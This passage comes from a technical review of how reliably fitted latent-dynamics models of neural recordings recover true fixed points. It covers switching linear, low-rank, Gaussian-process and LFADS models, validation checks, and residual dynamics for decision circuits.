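An injective readout can be the wrong choice when a recording omits relevant neurons, because a continuous injective readout cannot have more latent variables than recorded neurons. In the earlier two-neuron example, the correct model needs a hidden second variable. If the current rate had to determine the whole latent state, the model could not include that variable, and the false self-excitation would be the only explanation left.

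### Linear pieces and their boundaries

In a recurrent switching linear model, a rule's fixed point is a fixed point of the model only if it lies in the region where that rule applies. If each region has at most one fixed point, a model with four regions has at most four, not counting behaviour at the boundaries.

A two-piece model of the flip-flop illustrates what can go wrong there:

dz/dt = −2(z + 1) for z < 0,  dz/dt = −2(z − 1) for z > 0

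The model's stable points at −1 and +1, which are the memories, have the correct locations and time constants. But the velocity jumps from −2 to +2 at the boundary without passing through zero, so the model has no unstable point. A state near 0 leaves immediately instead of lingering as it would in the real flip-flop, so the dynamics of switching between memories are wrong.

A jump in velocity at the boundary between two linear pieces can create false oscillations. If the velocity is +1 to the left of the boundary and −1 to the right, neither piece has a fixed point, but the state keeps jumping back and forth across the boundary. Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues (2024) found that recurrent switching models often produce such oscillations where the dynamics are uncertain. In *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, they proposed a model that blends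 neighbouring linear rules smoothly.

Blending restores the missing unstable point. If the weight on the right-hand rule rises as 1/(1 + e^(−z/s)), the two pieces above combine into

dz/dt = −2z + 2 tanh(z/(2s))

When the boundary width s is below 0.5, the model has an unstable point at 0 with eigenvalue 1/s − 2. The true eigenvalue is 1, but s = 0.1 gives 8. Setting s to 1/3 gives the right eigenvalue but moves the stable points to about ±0.86. The width therefore affects both the dynamics at the threshold (the unstable point) and the memories (the stable points).

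### Searching every region of a low-rank network

A low-rank piecewise-linear network also has linear dynamics within each region, but its velocity does not jump at the boundaries. The exhaustive search in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* relies on this structure. For simple threshold units, the latent dynamics are

τ dz/dt = −z + Σᵢ nᵢ max(mᵢ · z − hᵢ, 0)

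Unit i is active when mᵢ · z exceeds its threshold hᵢ, and nᵢ is the direction in which it then pushes the state. With two latent variables, each threshold is a straight line across the plane. Inside any region between the lines, the set S of active units is constant, and a fixed point has to satisfy

(I − Σ_{i∈S} nᵢmᵢᵀ) z = −Σ_{i∈S} nᵢhᵢ

The search solves this equation for every region and discards any solution that lies outside that region. N units have 2^N possible combinations of active and inactive units, but most of these never occur. In two dimensions, each unit switches between active and inactive across a line. A new line crosses each existing line at most once, so N lines create at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions. For 100 units, the search solves at most 5,051 small problems instead of about 10³⁰.

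The reduction in the number of regions to search is smaller for models with more latent variables. With N units and R latent variables, the maximum number of regions grows roughly as N^R. A network of 1,000 units with five latent variables could have about 8 trillion regions, too many to search routinely.

In a teacher-student test, researchers fitted a student network to the activity of a rank-2 teacher network that had learned to remember an angle after a brief pulse. The student recovered the teacher's approximate ring of fixed points, which the researchers found with the exhaustive search. The test was favourable because the student had the same form and rank as the teacher and received the true inputs.

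Low-rank models that reproduce the data about equally well can still differ substantially in their latent activity. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics*, simulated 20 neurons driven by two independent chaotic systems. Several kinds of low-rank network reconstructed the activity with an R² of about 0.85. A measure of dependence between the two groups of latent variables was about 0.1 for the true system, 0.86 for a standard low-rank network, and 0.13 for a network trained to keep the groups independent. The researchers compared latent activity, not fixed points, but a model that mixes two independent systems could mislead readers about which variables store which information.

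### Fixed points with uncertainty

Even an exact search for fixed points assumes that the fitted dynamics are known. Hu and colleagues instead model the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The fitted model gives an expected velocity and an uncertainty at each latent state. They then map the probability that every component of the velocity is smaller in magnitude than a chosen limit.

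Uncertainty in the fitted dynamics matters most away from the data. Suppose the expected velocity at a state is zero, and the state counts as a slow or fixed point if its speed is below 0.1. If the standard deviation of the velocity is 0.05, the probability of a slow or fixed point there is 95 percent. If the standard deviation is 1, the probability is 8 percent. Searching only the average dynamics would give the same fixed point in both cases.

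Hu and colleagues tested their model on two rotating linear systems, one clockwise and one counterclockwise, joined smoothly at a boundary. From the simulated spikes of 50 neurons in 30 trials, the model located the true fixed points well. A more generic Gaussian process also produced a fixed point that the true system did not have, outside the region the true states had visited. Many generic Gaussian processes return to an expected velocity of zero far from the data, so they can easily have spurious fixed points there. The test favored Hu and colleagues' model, because the true system had two smoothly joined linear pieces and they set the model to use two.

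Hu and colleagues reanalysed a recording of 104 neurons in the hypothalamus of a mouse that encountered two intruders. Nair and colleagues had previously fitted a switching linear model to these data and found an approximate line attractor. The new model, with two latent variables and four linear regions, gave a high probability of slow dynamics in a similar place. This is evidence that the result does not depend on the earlier model's abrupt switching. But the probability is conditional on the latent variables and the absence of external input, and it does not account for unrecorded neurons that might have produced a false line attractor. Hu and colleagues also caution that their fitting method tends to underestimate uncertainty.

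The Gaussian process model of Rosinski and colleagues treats the fixed points and their Jacobians as parameters. The modeller chooses the number of fixed points, and the fitting procedure finds their positions. If the modeller chooses more fixed points than the true system has, at least one must be spurious. Hu and colleagues point out that this type of model can also have more fixed points than the modeller specified, because the function can pass through zero elsewhere.

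Rosinski and colleagues tested their model on a simulated decision circuit with 1,600 excitatory neurons, including two groups of 240 that favoured opposite choices. With two latent variables, the fitted model had a stable point for each choice, a saddle, and an unstable point, which matches the competition between the two groups. But the simulation used 11 stimulus strengths and removed the stimulus after one second, while the model had a single set of dynamics and no input. The circuit's fixed points can change with the stimulus, so the recovered ones are best read as a summary of the whole trial.

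When fitted to recordings from mouse frontal cortex during a delay before a left or right lick, the model again had dynamics consistent with two stable states. But one fixed point appeared to be wrong, and it returned whenever the researchers refitted the model from a different random start. They suggest that 59 neurons and 163 trials may be too few to determine the fixed points reliably. They propose starting with more fixed points than needed and removing those the data do not support.

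### Models that change with the condition

Some models have different dynamics for each experimental condition, which can make a collection of separate fixed points look like a continuous attractor. *Modeling Neural Activity with Conditionally Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) applies such a model to neurons that track a mouse's head direction. The measured direction θ determines the matrix A(θ) of a linear model. The fitted model has a fixed point for each direction, and together these points form a ring.

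In a true ring attractor, all these fixed points exist under the same input, so the circuit can store a direction without an input that specifies it. The fitted model has only one of them for any given input. A circuit with no memory that followed an external head-direction signal could produce the same ring of fixed points. The ring therefore describes how activity varies with direction, but does not show that the circuit stores direction.

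The same issue complicates a test in *JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026). *JEDI* uses one network to generate the connection weights of another. From a short list of numbers specific to each stretch of data, the first network produces a low-rank recurrent network that reproduces that stretch. The data came from an artificial network trained on the memory task that Driscoll and colleagues had analysed, so the researchers knew what fixed points to expect. They used 36 directions, 20 variations of each and four phases of the task, which gave 2,880 stretches of activity.

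The models reproduced the activity with an R² of 0.94. When the researchers plotted the fixed points from the fitted networks together, they saw a central point in the first phase and an approximate ring later, much like the source network's fixed points. The comparison was qualitative, so it does not show how accurate the eigenvalues or the number of fixed points were. The combined plot would show a ring even if each fitted network had only one fixed point, at the direction for its own trial. A stricter test would check whether a single fitted network has the whole ring during the memory phase.

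In another test, Jamkhandi and colleagues drove a random network with sine waves of 1 to 10 Hz and fitted its activity with networks that received no input. As the frequency increased, the eigenvalues of the fitted low-rank weights spread further along the imaginary axis, which implies faster rotation. Only the input had changed, since the source network's internal connections stayed the same. The fitted weights and their eigenvalues therefore describe the circuit and its input together, not the circuit alone. Jamkhandi and colleagues count the result as a success because the eigenvalues reflect the frequency in the data.

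### Knowing which connections exist

A simulated larval zebrafish provides the clearest case of a constraint separating a true mechanism from a false one. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) recorded 36 units from a simulated circuit that turns visual motion into swimming. Signals pass from the retina through the early and then the late pretectum to neurons that command movement. The dataset had 400,000 time steps of 1 millisecond each. Three patterns of visual motion were used to train and test the models, and a fourth was used to test whether they generalised.

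For a constant visual input and constant behaviour, this circuit has exactly one fixed point. Activity h in the early pretectum follows

h_t = (1 − α)h_{t−1} + αΦ(u)

where Φ(u) is the response to the visual signal u. It settles at h = Φ(u), with a time constant of about 100 milliseconds at rest (α = 0.01) and 500 milliseconds during swimming (α = 0.002). The late pretectum responds instantly to the early pretectum and has no recurrent connections of its own. The command neurons average their input over time in the same way as the early pretectum, so they also settle at a single point.

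The researchers used a language model to write and improve hundreds of candidate models, selecting for accurate prediction on the familiar stimuli. Without further constraints, the best candidate had almost a tenth of the error of standard forecasting methods, but it failed on the unfamiliar stimulus and had the wrong mechanism. It made little use of the connections from the early to the late pretectum. Instead, it used false recurrent connections within the late pretectum to store information that the real circuit receives from the senses. It also produced false oscillations and the wrong decay rates after a disturbance.

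A second search added information about which connections exist and how the circuit is organised, but not the strengths of the connections. The best model from this search recovered the correct pattern of excitation and inhibition between the early and late pretectum. Its error in effective connectivity, calculated from Jacobians, was more than 30 times smaller than for the best model from the first search, and its error in the response to a disturbance was more than five times smaller. The top 50 models from each search showed the same overall difference.

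Lueckmann and colleagues did not search for fixed points, but knowing that a population has no recurrent connections rules out the wrong time constants and extra stable states that false recurrence within it could cause. The researchers supplied this fact themselves, and the model learned the signs and strengths of the remaining connections from the data.

The test was also easier than a real experiment, because the models had access to every relevant unit, the sensory input and the animal's movements. Without the sensory input, the true circuit model predicted worse than a simple average of past activity, because its activity decayed to rest while the stimulus sustained the real activity. Choosing the best predictor without that input would therefore have meant rejecting the correct dynamics.

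## Whether prediction or agreement between models selects the right fixed points

A researcher who fits a model to a real recording cannot compare the model's fixed points with the true ones. Researchers usually check instead whether the model predicts data not used to fit it, or whether several separately fitted models have the same fixed points. Simulations can show how reliable each check is, because their true fixed points are known.

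### Good predictions and invented features

Versteeg and colleagues tested prediction on a network that had learned the three-bit flip-flop and kept its eight memories at the corners of a cube. They simulated spikes from it and fitted 35 neural differential equations to those spikes, five at each of seven sizes from 2 to 64 latent variables. Every model received the true inputs. Four measures describe each fit:

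- Rate R² is the share of the variance in the true firing rates that the predicted rates explain. It requires the true rates.
- Co-smoothing measures how well the model predicts the spikes of some neurons from the spikes of others. The score is the improvement over predicting each neuron's average rate, in bits per spike. It requires only the recording.
- State R² is the share of the variance in the model's latent activity that an affine function of the true latent activity explains. Invented features lower it. It requires the true latent states.
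- Cycle-consistency is the share of the variance in the latent activity that a linear map can regenerate from the model's own predicted rates (on a log scale). It requires only the fitted model and the recording.

If a model has a latent variable that its readout does not use, and this variable accounts for a quarter of the latent variance, then cycle-consistency is at most about 0.75, because no map from the predicted rates can reconstruct that variable.

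Models with two latent variables predicted the rates poorly. Prediction stopped improving by 8 to 16 latent variables, but State R² and cycle-consistency kept falling as the models grew. A researcher who chose by prediction alone would have had no reason to avoid the largest models, even though their latent activity contained the most structure absent from the true system.

Across the 35 models, co-smoothing closely tracked Rate R², and cycle-consistency tracked State R². This is encouraging for work on real recordings, because the measures that don't require ground truth ranked the models almost the same way as those that do. But the simulated neurons had the kind of readout that linear cycle-consistency assumes. The toolkit also includes a nonlinear version of the measure for other readouts.

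All four measures concern activity along the recorded trajectories, so they can miss fixed points. In the earlier model with the extra variable q, where dq/dt = q − q³, q never changes if every trial starts at q = 1. It then adds no variance, so State R² and cycle-consistency can both be perfect even though the model has fixed points at q = 0 and q = −1 that the source system lacks.

To compare the models more directly, Versteeg and colleagues searched for fixed points at zero input in neural differential equations and gated networks, each with 8 and 64 latent variables. They plotted the points after a linear projection onto the three stored bits. The projection gives all the models the same orientation, but it discards most of a 64-dimensional space. Two fixed points that differ only in a variable the model invented can land on the same corner of the cube, so the plot is better suited to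 finding a missing memory than a duplicated one.

They also compared Lyapunov exponents (average growth rates of small perturbations). The models whose largest exponent best matched the true network's had 8 to 16 latent variables. A flip-flop spends most of its time near its stable points, so this exponent probably reflects the slowest time constant there. This comparison favours the same models as the other measures do. At these sizes, prediction is already good and spurious fixed points are only beginning to appear.

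### A memory stored in the timing of an oscillation

In another of the toolkit's tests, better prediction came with a worse account of the mechanism. While receiving an oscillating input, the source network had to remember which of two stimuli it had been given. It produced its own oscillation, phase-shifted by 0.2π after one stimulus and by 1.2π after the other. Its activity followed overlapping rings in the two cases, and it stored the memory in the timing of its motion around them.

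Versteeg and colleagues simulated 600 neurons that fired about twice per second and fitted LFADS models of several sizes to their activity. As model size increased, Rate R² rose from 0.68 to 0.77 while State R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The fitted models put the two stimuli in separate regions of the latent space, which suggests a memory stored in the level of activity. Someone who took these models literally might look for two attractors, one per stimulus, that the source network does not have.

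Even the models with a State R² above 0.92 did not recover the phase code, though a value of 0.92 would normally seem reassuring. The measure weights every latent variable by its variance, so a separation between the two conditions that accounts for little of the variance has little effect on the score, even though it can change the apparent mechanism.

### Equal predictions from different energy landscapes

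Even with a single latent variable, held-out data may not select the right fixed points. Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, used a model in which the latent state x moves downhill in an energy landscape Φ while noise pushes it around:

dx/dt = −DΦ′(x) + √(2D) ξ(t)

D sets the strength of the noise ξ. Each neuron fires randomly at a rate that depends on x. Without the noise, the minima of Φ are stable fixed points and the maxima are unstable ones, so the fitted curve shows the fixed points directly.

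When landscapes were fitted step by step to spikes simulated from known landscapes, the likelihood of held-out data rose quickly and then stayed almost flat for many steps. The correct landscape appeared early on this plateau. Later models had spurious features but predicted nearly as well and generated spikes with almost the same statistics.

A small example explains why prediction is so insensitive. Over a long time, the probability of finding the state at x is proportional to e^(−Φ(x)). The landscape Φ = x²/2 has one minimum, at 0. Now add a ripple:

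Φ = x²/2 + 0.02 cos(10x)

The slope is x − 0.2 sin(10x), which is zero at 0 and at about ±0.19. The ripple has replaced one stable point with two stable points and an unstable one between them, but it changes the probability of each state by only about 2 percent. The barrier between the new stable points is less than 0.01 high, and noise carries the state over barriers much lower than 1 almost at once, so the activity hardly changes. When a model includes noise, the height of the barriers is therefore more informative than the number of fixed points.

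Choosing the model with the highest held-out likelihood gave a landscape close to the true one in some simulated datasets and one with spurious features in others. The held-out data are noisy too, so which model on the plateau scores highest is a matter of chance. When Genkin and Engel drew new data at every fitting step, which imitates an unlimited recording, the fit reliably recovered the true landscape.

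Their alternative is to fit two halves of the data separately and keep only the features that both fits share. The same feature can appear at different steps in the two fits, so they compare landscapes of equal complexity, which they define as the negative entropy of the latent trajectories. The two landscapes nearly coincide at low complexity but diverge beyond some level, because each starts to fit the noise in its own half. In their simulations, the most complex landscapes that still agreed were close to the true landscape.

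They applied the method to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where spiking alternates irregularly between vigorous and faint. Models chosen by prediction differed between datasets, while those chosen by agreement had two minima and were consistent across the halves and across recording channels. This supports the view that the activity moves between two metastable states rather than fluctuating around one. But the model has no external input, and an outside signal switching between two levels could produce the same two minima in every channel.

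Splitting the data protects only against errors that vary from sample to sample. In the earlier circuit with one recorded and one hidden neuron, each half of a long recording gives the same false self-connection, so the two fits agree on a time constant that is much too long.

### Testing for superfluous states with a few trials

Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, looked for a prediction test that does penalise invented features. They used hidden Markov models, which jump between discrete states with fixed probabilities, and in which each neuron's probability of firing depends on the state. Their source system cycled through four states, with occasional random jumps. They trained 400 models on its output, each with 4 to 15 states.

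All 400 models predicted held-out neurons well. Regression could reconstruct the true states from any model's states with little error. The accuracy of regression from the true states to a model's states varied widely and had little relation to co-smoothing. The models that did well on this second regression contained the four-state cycle and rarely used any other states. One of the worst had the cycle plus a branch of extra states leading into it and others leading out. These extra states gave the neurons the same firing probabilities as the true states did, so they did not affect the predictions.

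The proposed remedy is few-shot co-smoothing. The researcher freezes the fitted model and trains a new readout for a separate group of neurons on only k trials. Models with duplicate states should do worse because each copy's firing probabilities have to be estimated from fewer observations.

For example, suppose a neuron fires with probability p in a state that lasts two time steps. If the model represents this with one state, k trials give 2k observations, and the estimate of p has variance p(1 − p)/(2k). If the model uses a separate copy of the state for each time step, each copy gets k observations and the variance doubles. The expected loss in log-likelihood is about 1/k per trial, compared with 1/(2k) for the single state. The difference is 0.08 for k = 6 and under 0.001 for k = 600, which is why ordinary co-smoothing misses the difference.

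Among the simulated models with nearly optimal co-smoothing, the 6-trial score was strongly related to the amount of superfluous activity. Dabholkar and Barak then fitted LFADS models and transformers to recordings from monkeys reaching through mazes. The true states were unknown for these recordings, so they measured how well each model's latent activity could be predicted from that of every other model. They reasoned that all good models contain the true activity, so the model that the others predict best should have the least superfluous activity. This cross-decoding measure was related to few-shot scores but not to ordinary co-smoothing. Two LFADS models with co-smoothing scores of 0.3647 and 0.3643 bits per spike had clearly different cross-decoding results.

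The evidence from recordings comes from one dataset, and the researchers chose k and the strength of the readout's penalty so that the test would separate their models. The test can also favour a wrong model if the true system is complicated. For example, a correct model of a long feedforward chain needs many latent variables, while a wrong model with a line attractor may need only a few. The correct model's new readout would then have more to learn from the same few trials, so few-shot prediction would probably favour the smaller, wrong model.

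Cross-decoding has a related weakness, since a feature that all the models share but the source system lacks would still count as real.

### Correct hidden states with incorrect velocities

A model can have accurate latent states and still move through them at the wrong velocity. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, demonstrated this with the classic equations for a neuron's electrical activity. The voltage V depends on three hidden gates, called n, m and h. Each gate x follows

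dx/dt = (x∞(V) − x)/τ(V)

At a constant voltage, x∞ is the gate's stable fixed point and τ its time constant.

The researchers trained models on simulated current and voltage only. The error in predicting the next 20 milliseconds fell from 0.63 with one latent variable to 0.45 with three, and the spread between random starts fell from 0.039 with two to 0.0004 with three. Prediction therefore indicated the true number of gates.

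They next fitted a simple function that computes the gates from the latent state and the voltage. With three latent variables, it explained more than 99 percent of the variance in the gates for new trajectories of familiar kinds, but only 38 percent for new kinds of stimulus protocols. With six latent variables, the figure for the new protocols rose to 84 percent. Extra latent variables therefore helped here, unlike in the flip-flop, and always choosing the smallest adequate model would have been a mistake.

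The last test compared velocities. In simulated voltage-clamp experiments, where the experimenter controls the voltage, the decoded values of m had an R² above 0.99. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because the voltage alone gave 0.976. When Zang and colleagues converted the models' velocities into the coordinates of the gates, the velocities agreed poorly with the true equations for m.

Small errors in a fast variable can produce large errors in velocity. If the decoded gate differs from the true gate by e, then

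error in velocity = r − e/τ

where r is the difference between the model's velocity and the velocity that the true equation gives at the decoded state. An error of 0.01 contributes 0.1 per millisecond if τ is 0.1 milliseconds, but only 0.002 if τ is 5 milliseconds. The two terms can cancel or add up, so models with the same state accuracy can have very different velocity errors. The comparison method itself was probably not to blame, since it gave high agreement for m when the researchers applied it to the true gates in known, invertible coordinates.

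Zang and colleagues did not search for fixed points. But fixed points and their time constants both depend on the velocities, so a model with accurate states can still get either wrong. González Laiz and colleagues' fit to the Lorenz system also had accurate states but poor dynamics.

### The case for trusting agreement

The best evidence that agreement between models is informative comes from networks trained on tasks. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks per task, using 30 random starts for each of 96 combinations of architecture, nonlinearity, size and weight penalty. The tasks were the three-bit flip-flop, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, and adding up one of two noisy inputs.

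For the flip-flop task, each network was reduced to a graph. The graph's nodes are the network's fixed points, including very slow points, and its connections come from starting the network 100 times a small distance from each fixed point and counting where it ended up. Networks with different architectures had very similar graphs, even though the shapes of their activity differed systematically. On the adding task, all the architectures had approximate line attractors.

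The comparison slightly overstates how well the networks agree on the number of fixed points. The method requires every network to have the same number, so the researchers discarded networks that did not have the most common number, which were less than 10 percent of the population.

Time constants agreed less well. On the adding task, the simplest networks stored the total in one pattern with an eigenvalue of 1, while gated networks had many eigenvalues close to 1. The line attractor score, which compares the two longest time constants, would therefore be high for the simplest networks and low for the gated ones. Agreement on the arrangement of fixed points does not justify a claim about the number of slow directions.

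The measure of agreement also affects the conclusion. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that a common measure of geometric similarity could rate a trained and an untrained network as more alike than two trained networks with different nonlinearities. Dynamical Similarity Analysis instead compares how activity changes over time. In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) found that it was the only one of three measures that correctly ranked networks by how many components of a task they had learned. However, it gives an overall distance, so two models could be close and still differ by a fixed point that activity rarely approaches.

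### Agreement from a shared bias

The networks in the 2019 study had different architectures, but they all learned by gradient descent with a penalty on large weights. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked whether other solutions exist that this training rarely finds. They first trained 40 standard networks per task, which converged on the familiar arrangements of fixed points. They then trained new networks with an added penalty for activity that could linearly predict a standard network's activity. The penalty did not apply to the part of the activity that produces the output, since every successful network needs it.

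The new networks stored three bits without the usual stable fixed points. The first had unstable fixed points surrounded by oscillations, and none that stabilised the eight outputs. The second had an unstable fixed point at every corner of the cube. A network can store a bit without stable fixed points if, for example, its state circles in one region for +1 and in another for −1, and the readout depends only on the region. On the task of remembering a direction, the ring of fixed points disappeared and the activity that encoded the direction rotated during the delay.

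The alternative networks usually performed somewhat worse than the standard ones under the training conditions, and their flip-flop outputs had small imperfections. But one outperformed the standard networks on the flip-flop when the noise was high, and another did so on the hardest trials of the direction task. The study examined only a few alternative networks, which is enough to show that the task does not require stable fixed points, but not enough to show how common such solutions are in brains.

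In a later paper, Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, traced the bias to small weights. Their simplest task is to reproduce a number after a delay T. Consider a network with one unit, an input weight b and a connection α from the unit to itself, and measure time in units of its time constant without that connection. After the delay, the activity has shrunk by a factor of e^(−(1−α)T). The output is correct if b = e^((1−α)T), so the sum of the squared weights is

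α² + e^(2(1−α)T)

When T is at least 1, this sum keeps falling as α rises to 1, so the solution that minimizes it is a line attractor, or as close to one as stability allows. The paper proves the corresponding result for linear networks of any size and shows that gradient descent from small starting weights finds a similar solution.

When activity is penalised instead of weights, the best networks keep activity low during most of the delay and amplify it through a long chain of patterns just before the answer is due. Their low activity makes them more sensitive to noise. In nonlinear networks, a strong weight penalty led to one stable fixed point per stimulus. These solutions disappeared when the researchers made the weight penalty small enough relative to the activity penalty.

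Qian and Pehlevan tested which balance best resembles a real circuit by training networks to reproduce one summary signal from the motor cortex of mice during a delayed response. They held out most of the response period as test data. Networks at either extreme predicted this period poorly because their activity faded too soon or did not fade at all, and networks with an intermediate balance predicted it best. The solution that standard training favours was therefore not the best match for this circuit, although many mechanisms could produce the same summary signal.

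Models fitted to recordings have to match both the data and the task, which should reduce the influence of such biases. But modellers often use the same small starting weights and weight penalties, and models fitted to the same recording also share its limitations. The four fitting methods that all found false attractors in a partly recorded network lacked data from the same neurons and used the same model equations.

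Agreement is strong evidence only if the models' errors are independent. Suppose each of three models has a 20 percent chance of containing a particular spurious fixed point. If the errors are independent, the probability that all three contain it is 0.8 percent. If the errors have a common cause, the probability can be as high as 20 percent, in which case the second and third models add no evidence.

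### Checks without ground truth

The table lists checks that researchers can run on a real recording. Checks that compare models should compare the predicted rates, stability and time constants of the fixed points, because models with similar prediction scores can have different fixed points.

| Check | Error it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Predict held-out neurons | Activity that the model fails to capture | Invented features and wrong velocities |
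| Regenerate the latent activity from the predicted rates | Latent activity that the readout hides | Features with a small effect on rates, and fixed points the state never visits |
| Train a new readout on a few trials | Duplicate or superfluous states | Wrong velocities, and real variables that a simpler model leaves out |
| Decode each model's latent activity from the others | Features peculiar to one model | Features that all the models invented |
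| Fit separate halves of the data | Features that come from noise in the sample | Errors that more data does not reduce |
| Change the architecture and starting weights | Features that depend on one design | Biases common to all the designs |
| Predict a new kind of condition | Dynamics that work only in familiar conditions | Errors that do not matter in the new condition either |

None of these checks establishes that the inputs are right. When Versteeg and colleagues made models infer their inputs, some reproduced the latent activity almost perfectly but had none of the relevant fixed points.

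A more demanding approach is to deliberately search for a rival model. Qian and Pehlevan's penalty could be adapted to fitted models by rewarding a good match to the recording and penalising similarity to the first model's latent activity. If this produces a model that predicts equally well without a given fixed point, the recording does not determine whether that fixed point exists. Failing to find a rival is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed one.

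Researchers can also test their whole procedure on simulations that resemble the experiment. The toolkit lets users set the task, the number of neurons, the noise and the readout. To test a claimed line attractor, researchers could simulate one circuit that has a line attractor and another that holds the same memory in a feedforward chain, record the same small fraction of neurons from each, and fit a model to each recording. If both fits contain a line attractor, finding one in a fit to the real data is little evidence that the real circuit has one. This test covers only the alternatives that researchers simulate.

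## Unknown inputs and the evidence from trial-to-trial variability

None of the checks in the previous section shows whether a circuit generated its activity or received it from outside. Suppose a latent variable starts at 1 and decays as z = e^(−t). Each of these systems produces exactly that trajectory:

| Dynamics | Input | Fixed points without input |
|---|---|---|
| dz/dt = −z | None | A stable point at 0 |
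| dz/dt = u | u = −e^(−t) | Every state |
| dz/dt = z + u | u = −2e^(−t) | An unstable point at 0 |

In every row, the right-hand side equals −e^(−t) along the trajectory. Without input, the system dz/dt = u would hold any value forever, and the system dz/dt = z + u would tend to move away from 0. In both systems, the input gradually drives z toward 0.

Given a trajectory z(t) and any function f, the input u = dz/dt − f(z) makes the system dz/dt = f(z) + u reproduce the trajectory. Therefore, if the modeller does not restrict the input, average activity does not constrain the fixed points.

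Variability around the average can distinguish the three systems. Suppose one trial starts at 1.1 instead of 1 and receives the same input. Its displacement δ from the average obeys dδ/dt = −δ in the system with the stable point, dδ/dt = 0 in the one with a continuum of fixed points, and dδ/dt = δ in the one with the unstable point. After two time units, the displacement has shrunk to 0.014, stayed at 0.1, or grown to 0.74. Neural activity always varies between repetitions of the same condition, so ordinary recordings contain many such displacements.

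### Models that infer their inputs

When LFADS infers inputs, a controller network produces them and a generator network supplies the dynamics. Versteeg and colleagues tested how errors in the inferred inputs affect the fixed points. They fitted LFADS models to simulated spikes from their three-bit flip-flop network without supplying the input pulses. Training penalised inferred inputs that departed from a chosen distribution, in which most values are close to zero and a few are large. The strength of this penalty differed between models.

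Input R² is the share of the variance in the true inputs that an affine function of the inferred inputs explains. It could be computed here because the true inputs were known. Many models predicted held-out neurons well and had high cycle-consistency, but their inferred inputs were very inaccurate. In some of them, the inferred inputs resembled the stored bits instead of the pulses that change the bits.

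The models' latent activity was almost identical to the true activity whether or not their inputs were accurate. But only the models with accurate inputs had the expected fixed points, which were stable at the corners of the cube and unstable between them. The example with inaccurate inputs had no fixed points at the corners and no unstable points anywhere. Versteeg and colleagues call this error "dynamical misattribution".

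For example, suppose the true circuit stores one bit and follows dz/dt = z − z³ + u, where the input u arrives in brief pulses. A fitted model could instead use the generator dz/dt = −z + u, with a controller that holds u at +1 or −1 for as long as the bit has that value. The state would then rest at +1 or −1, as in the true circuit, but the controller would store the bit. Without input, the generator has a single fixed point, at 0.

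The penalty discourages this solution because the solution requires input all the time, while the flip-flop requires it only during the pulses. As the penalty increased, the inferred inputs became more accurate, until the penalty was so strong that the models underfitted.

A penalty that favours brief inputs suits a flip-flop task, but it could give misleading results in other circuits. If an area only relays a signal that another area holds steady, its true input is sustained, and the same penalty would favour a model with attractors that the recorded area lacks. The choice of penalty therefore partly determines which fixed points the fitted model has, and the recording alone may not show which penalty is right.

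The test was also easier than a real experiment because the models had the correct number of input channels. Versteeg and colleagues warn that the settings that worked here are unlikely to work on data with different properties, and they have no way to measure input accuracy without ground truth.

### Residuals as natural perturbations

Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2021), in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, avoid inferring the input by studying residuals. A residual is the activity on one trial minus the average at the same moment over trials of the same condition. If the average z̄ obeys dz̄/dt = f(z̄) + u, and a single trial z̄ + δ receives the same input, subtracting one equation from the other gives

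dδ/dt = f(z̄ + δ) − f(z̄) ≈ J(z̄)δ

The input cancels, and small residuals evolve according to the Jacobian at the average state. As the average moves through the latent space, the Jacobian can change. The researchers therefore fit a separate matrix A_t for each time step and condition:

δ_{t+1} = A_t δ_t + noise

The eigenvalues of A_t show whether residuals decay, grow or rotate. A singular value above 1 means some residuals grow over the next step, which is a sign of non-normal dynamics if every eigenvalue is below 1 in magnitude.

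Ordinary regression would underestimate these eigenvalues, because spike counts measure the latent state with noise. Consider a single latent variable with δ_{t+1} = Aδ_t + noise and measurements y_t = δ_t + ν_t, where ν_t is independent from one step to the next. Let V be the variance of δ and R that of ν. Regressing y_{t+1} on y_t gives a slope of

A · V/(V + R)

If the two variances are equal, a true eigenvalue of 0.9 appears as 0.45, and a time constant of about 9.5 steps appears as about 1.3. More trials do not reduce this bias. It makes a slow direction look fast, so it could hide a line attractor.

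Galgali and colleagues correct for this with two-stage least squares, a method common in economics. They first predict the current residual from earlier ones. The measurement noise in earlier steps is unrelated to the current noise, so the prediction leaves the current noise out. They then regress the next residual on the prediction. With only one earlier step, the result is

Cov(y_{t+1}, y_{t−1}) / Cov(y_t, y_{t−1}) = A²V/(AV) = A

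The noise variance R has dropped out because neither covariance compares a measurement with itself.

The two-stage method was tested on simulated systems with three latent variables and 20 recorded ones. Halfway through each trial, the dynamics switched from slow to fast decay, from normal to non-normal, or from non-rotating to rotating. The two-stage estimates matched the true values before and after the switch, even when the strength of the latent noise changed at the same moment. Ordinary regression consistently gave eigenvalues that were too small. When the latent noise was very weak, the two-stage estimates were biased for every width of time bin, because the residuals then contained little information about the dynamics.

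### Three decision circuits with nearly the same average motion

The researchers next simulated three circuits that represent competing theories of how the brain makes decisions. In one, a saddle lies between the two choices, so small differences grow until the state reaches one of them. In another, a line attractor adds up the evidence. The third has a single stable point, and its activity follows the input with a delay.

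The circuits were compared using the average cosine similarity between their flow fields, which show the direction of motion at each state. A value of 1 means the flow fields point the same way at every state, and 0 means they are perpendicular on average. The effective dynamics combine the circuit's own dynamics with the input, and the residual dynamics describe motion relative to the average.

| Circuits compared | Effective dynamics | Residual dynamics |
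|---|---|---|
| Saddle and line attractor | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Saddle and stable point | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Line attractor and stable point | 0.95 | 0.58 |

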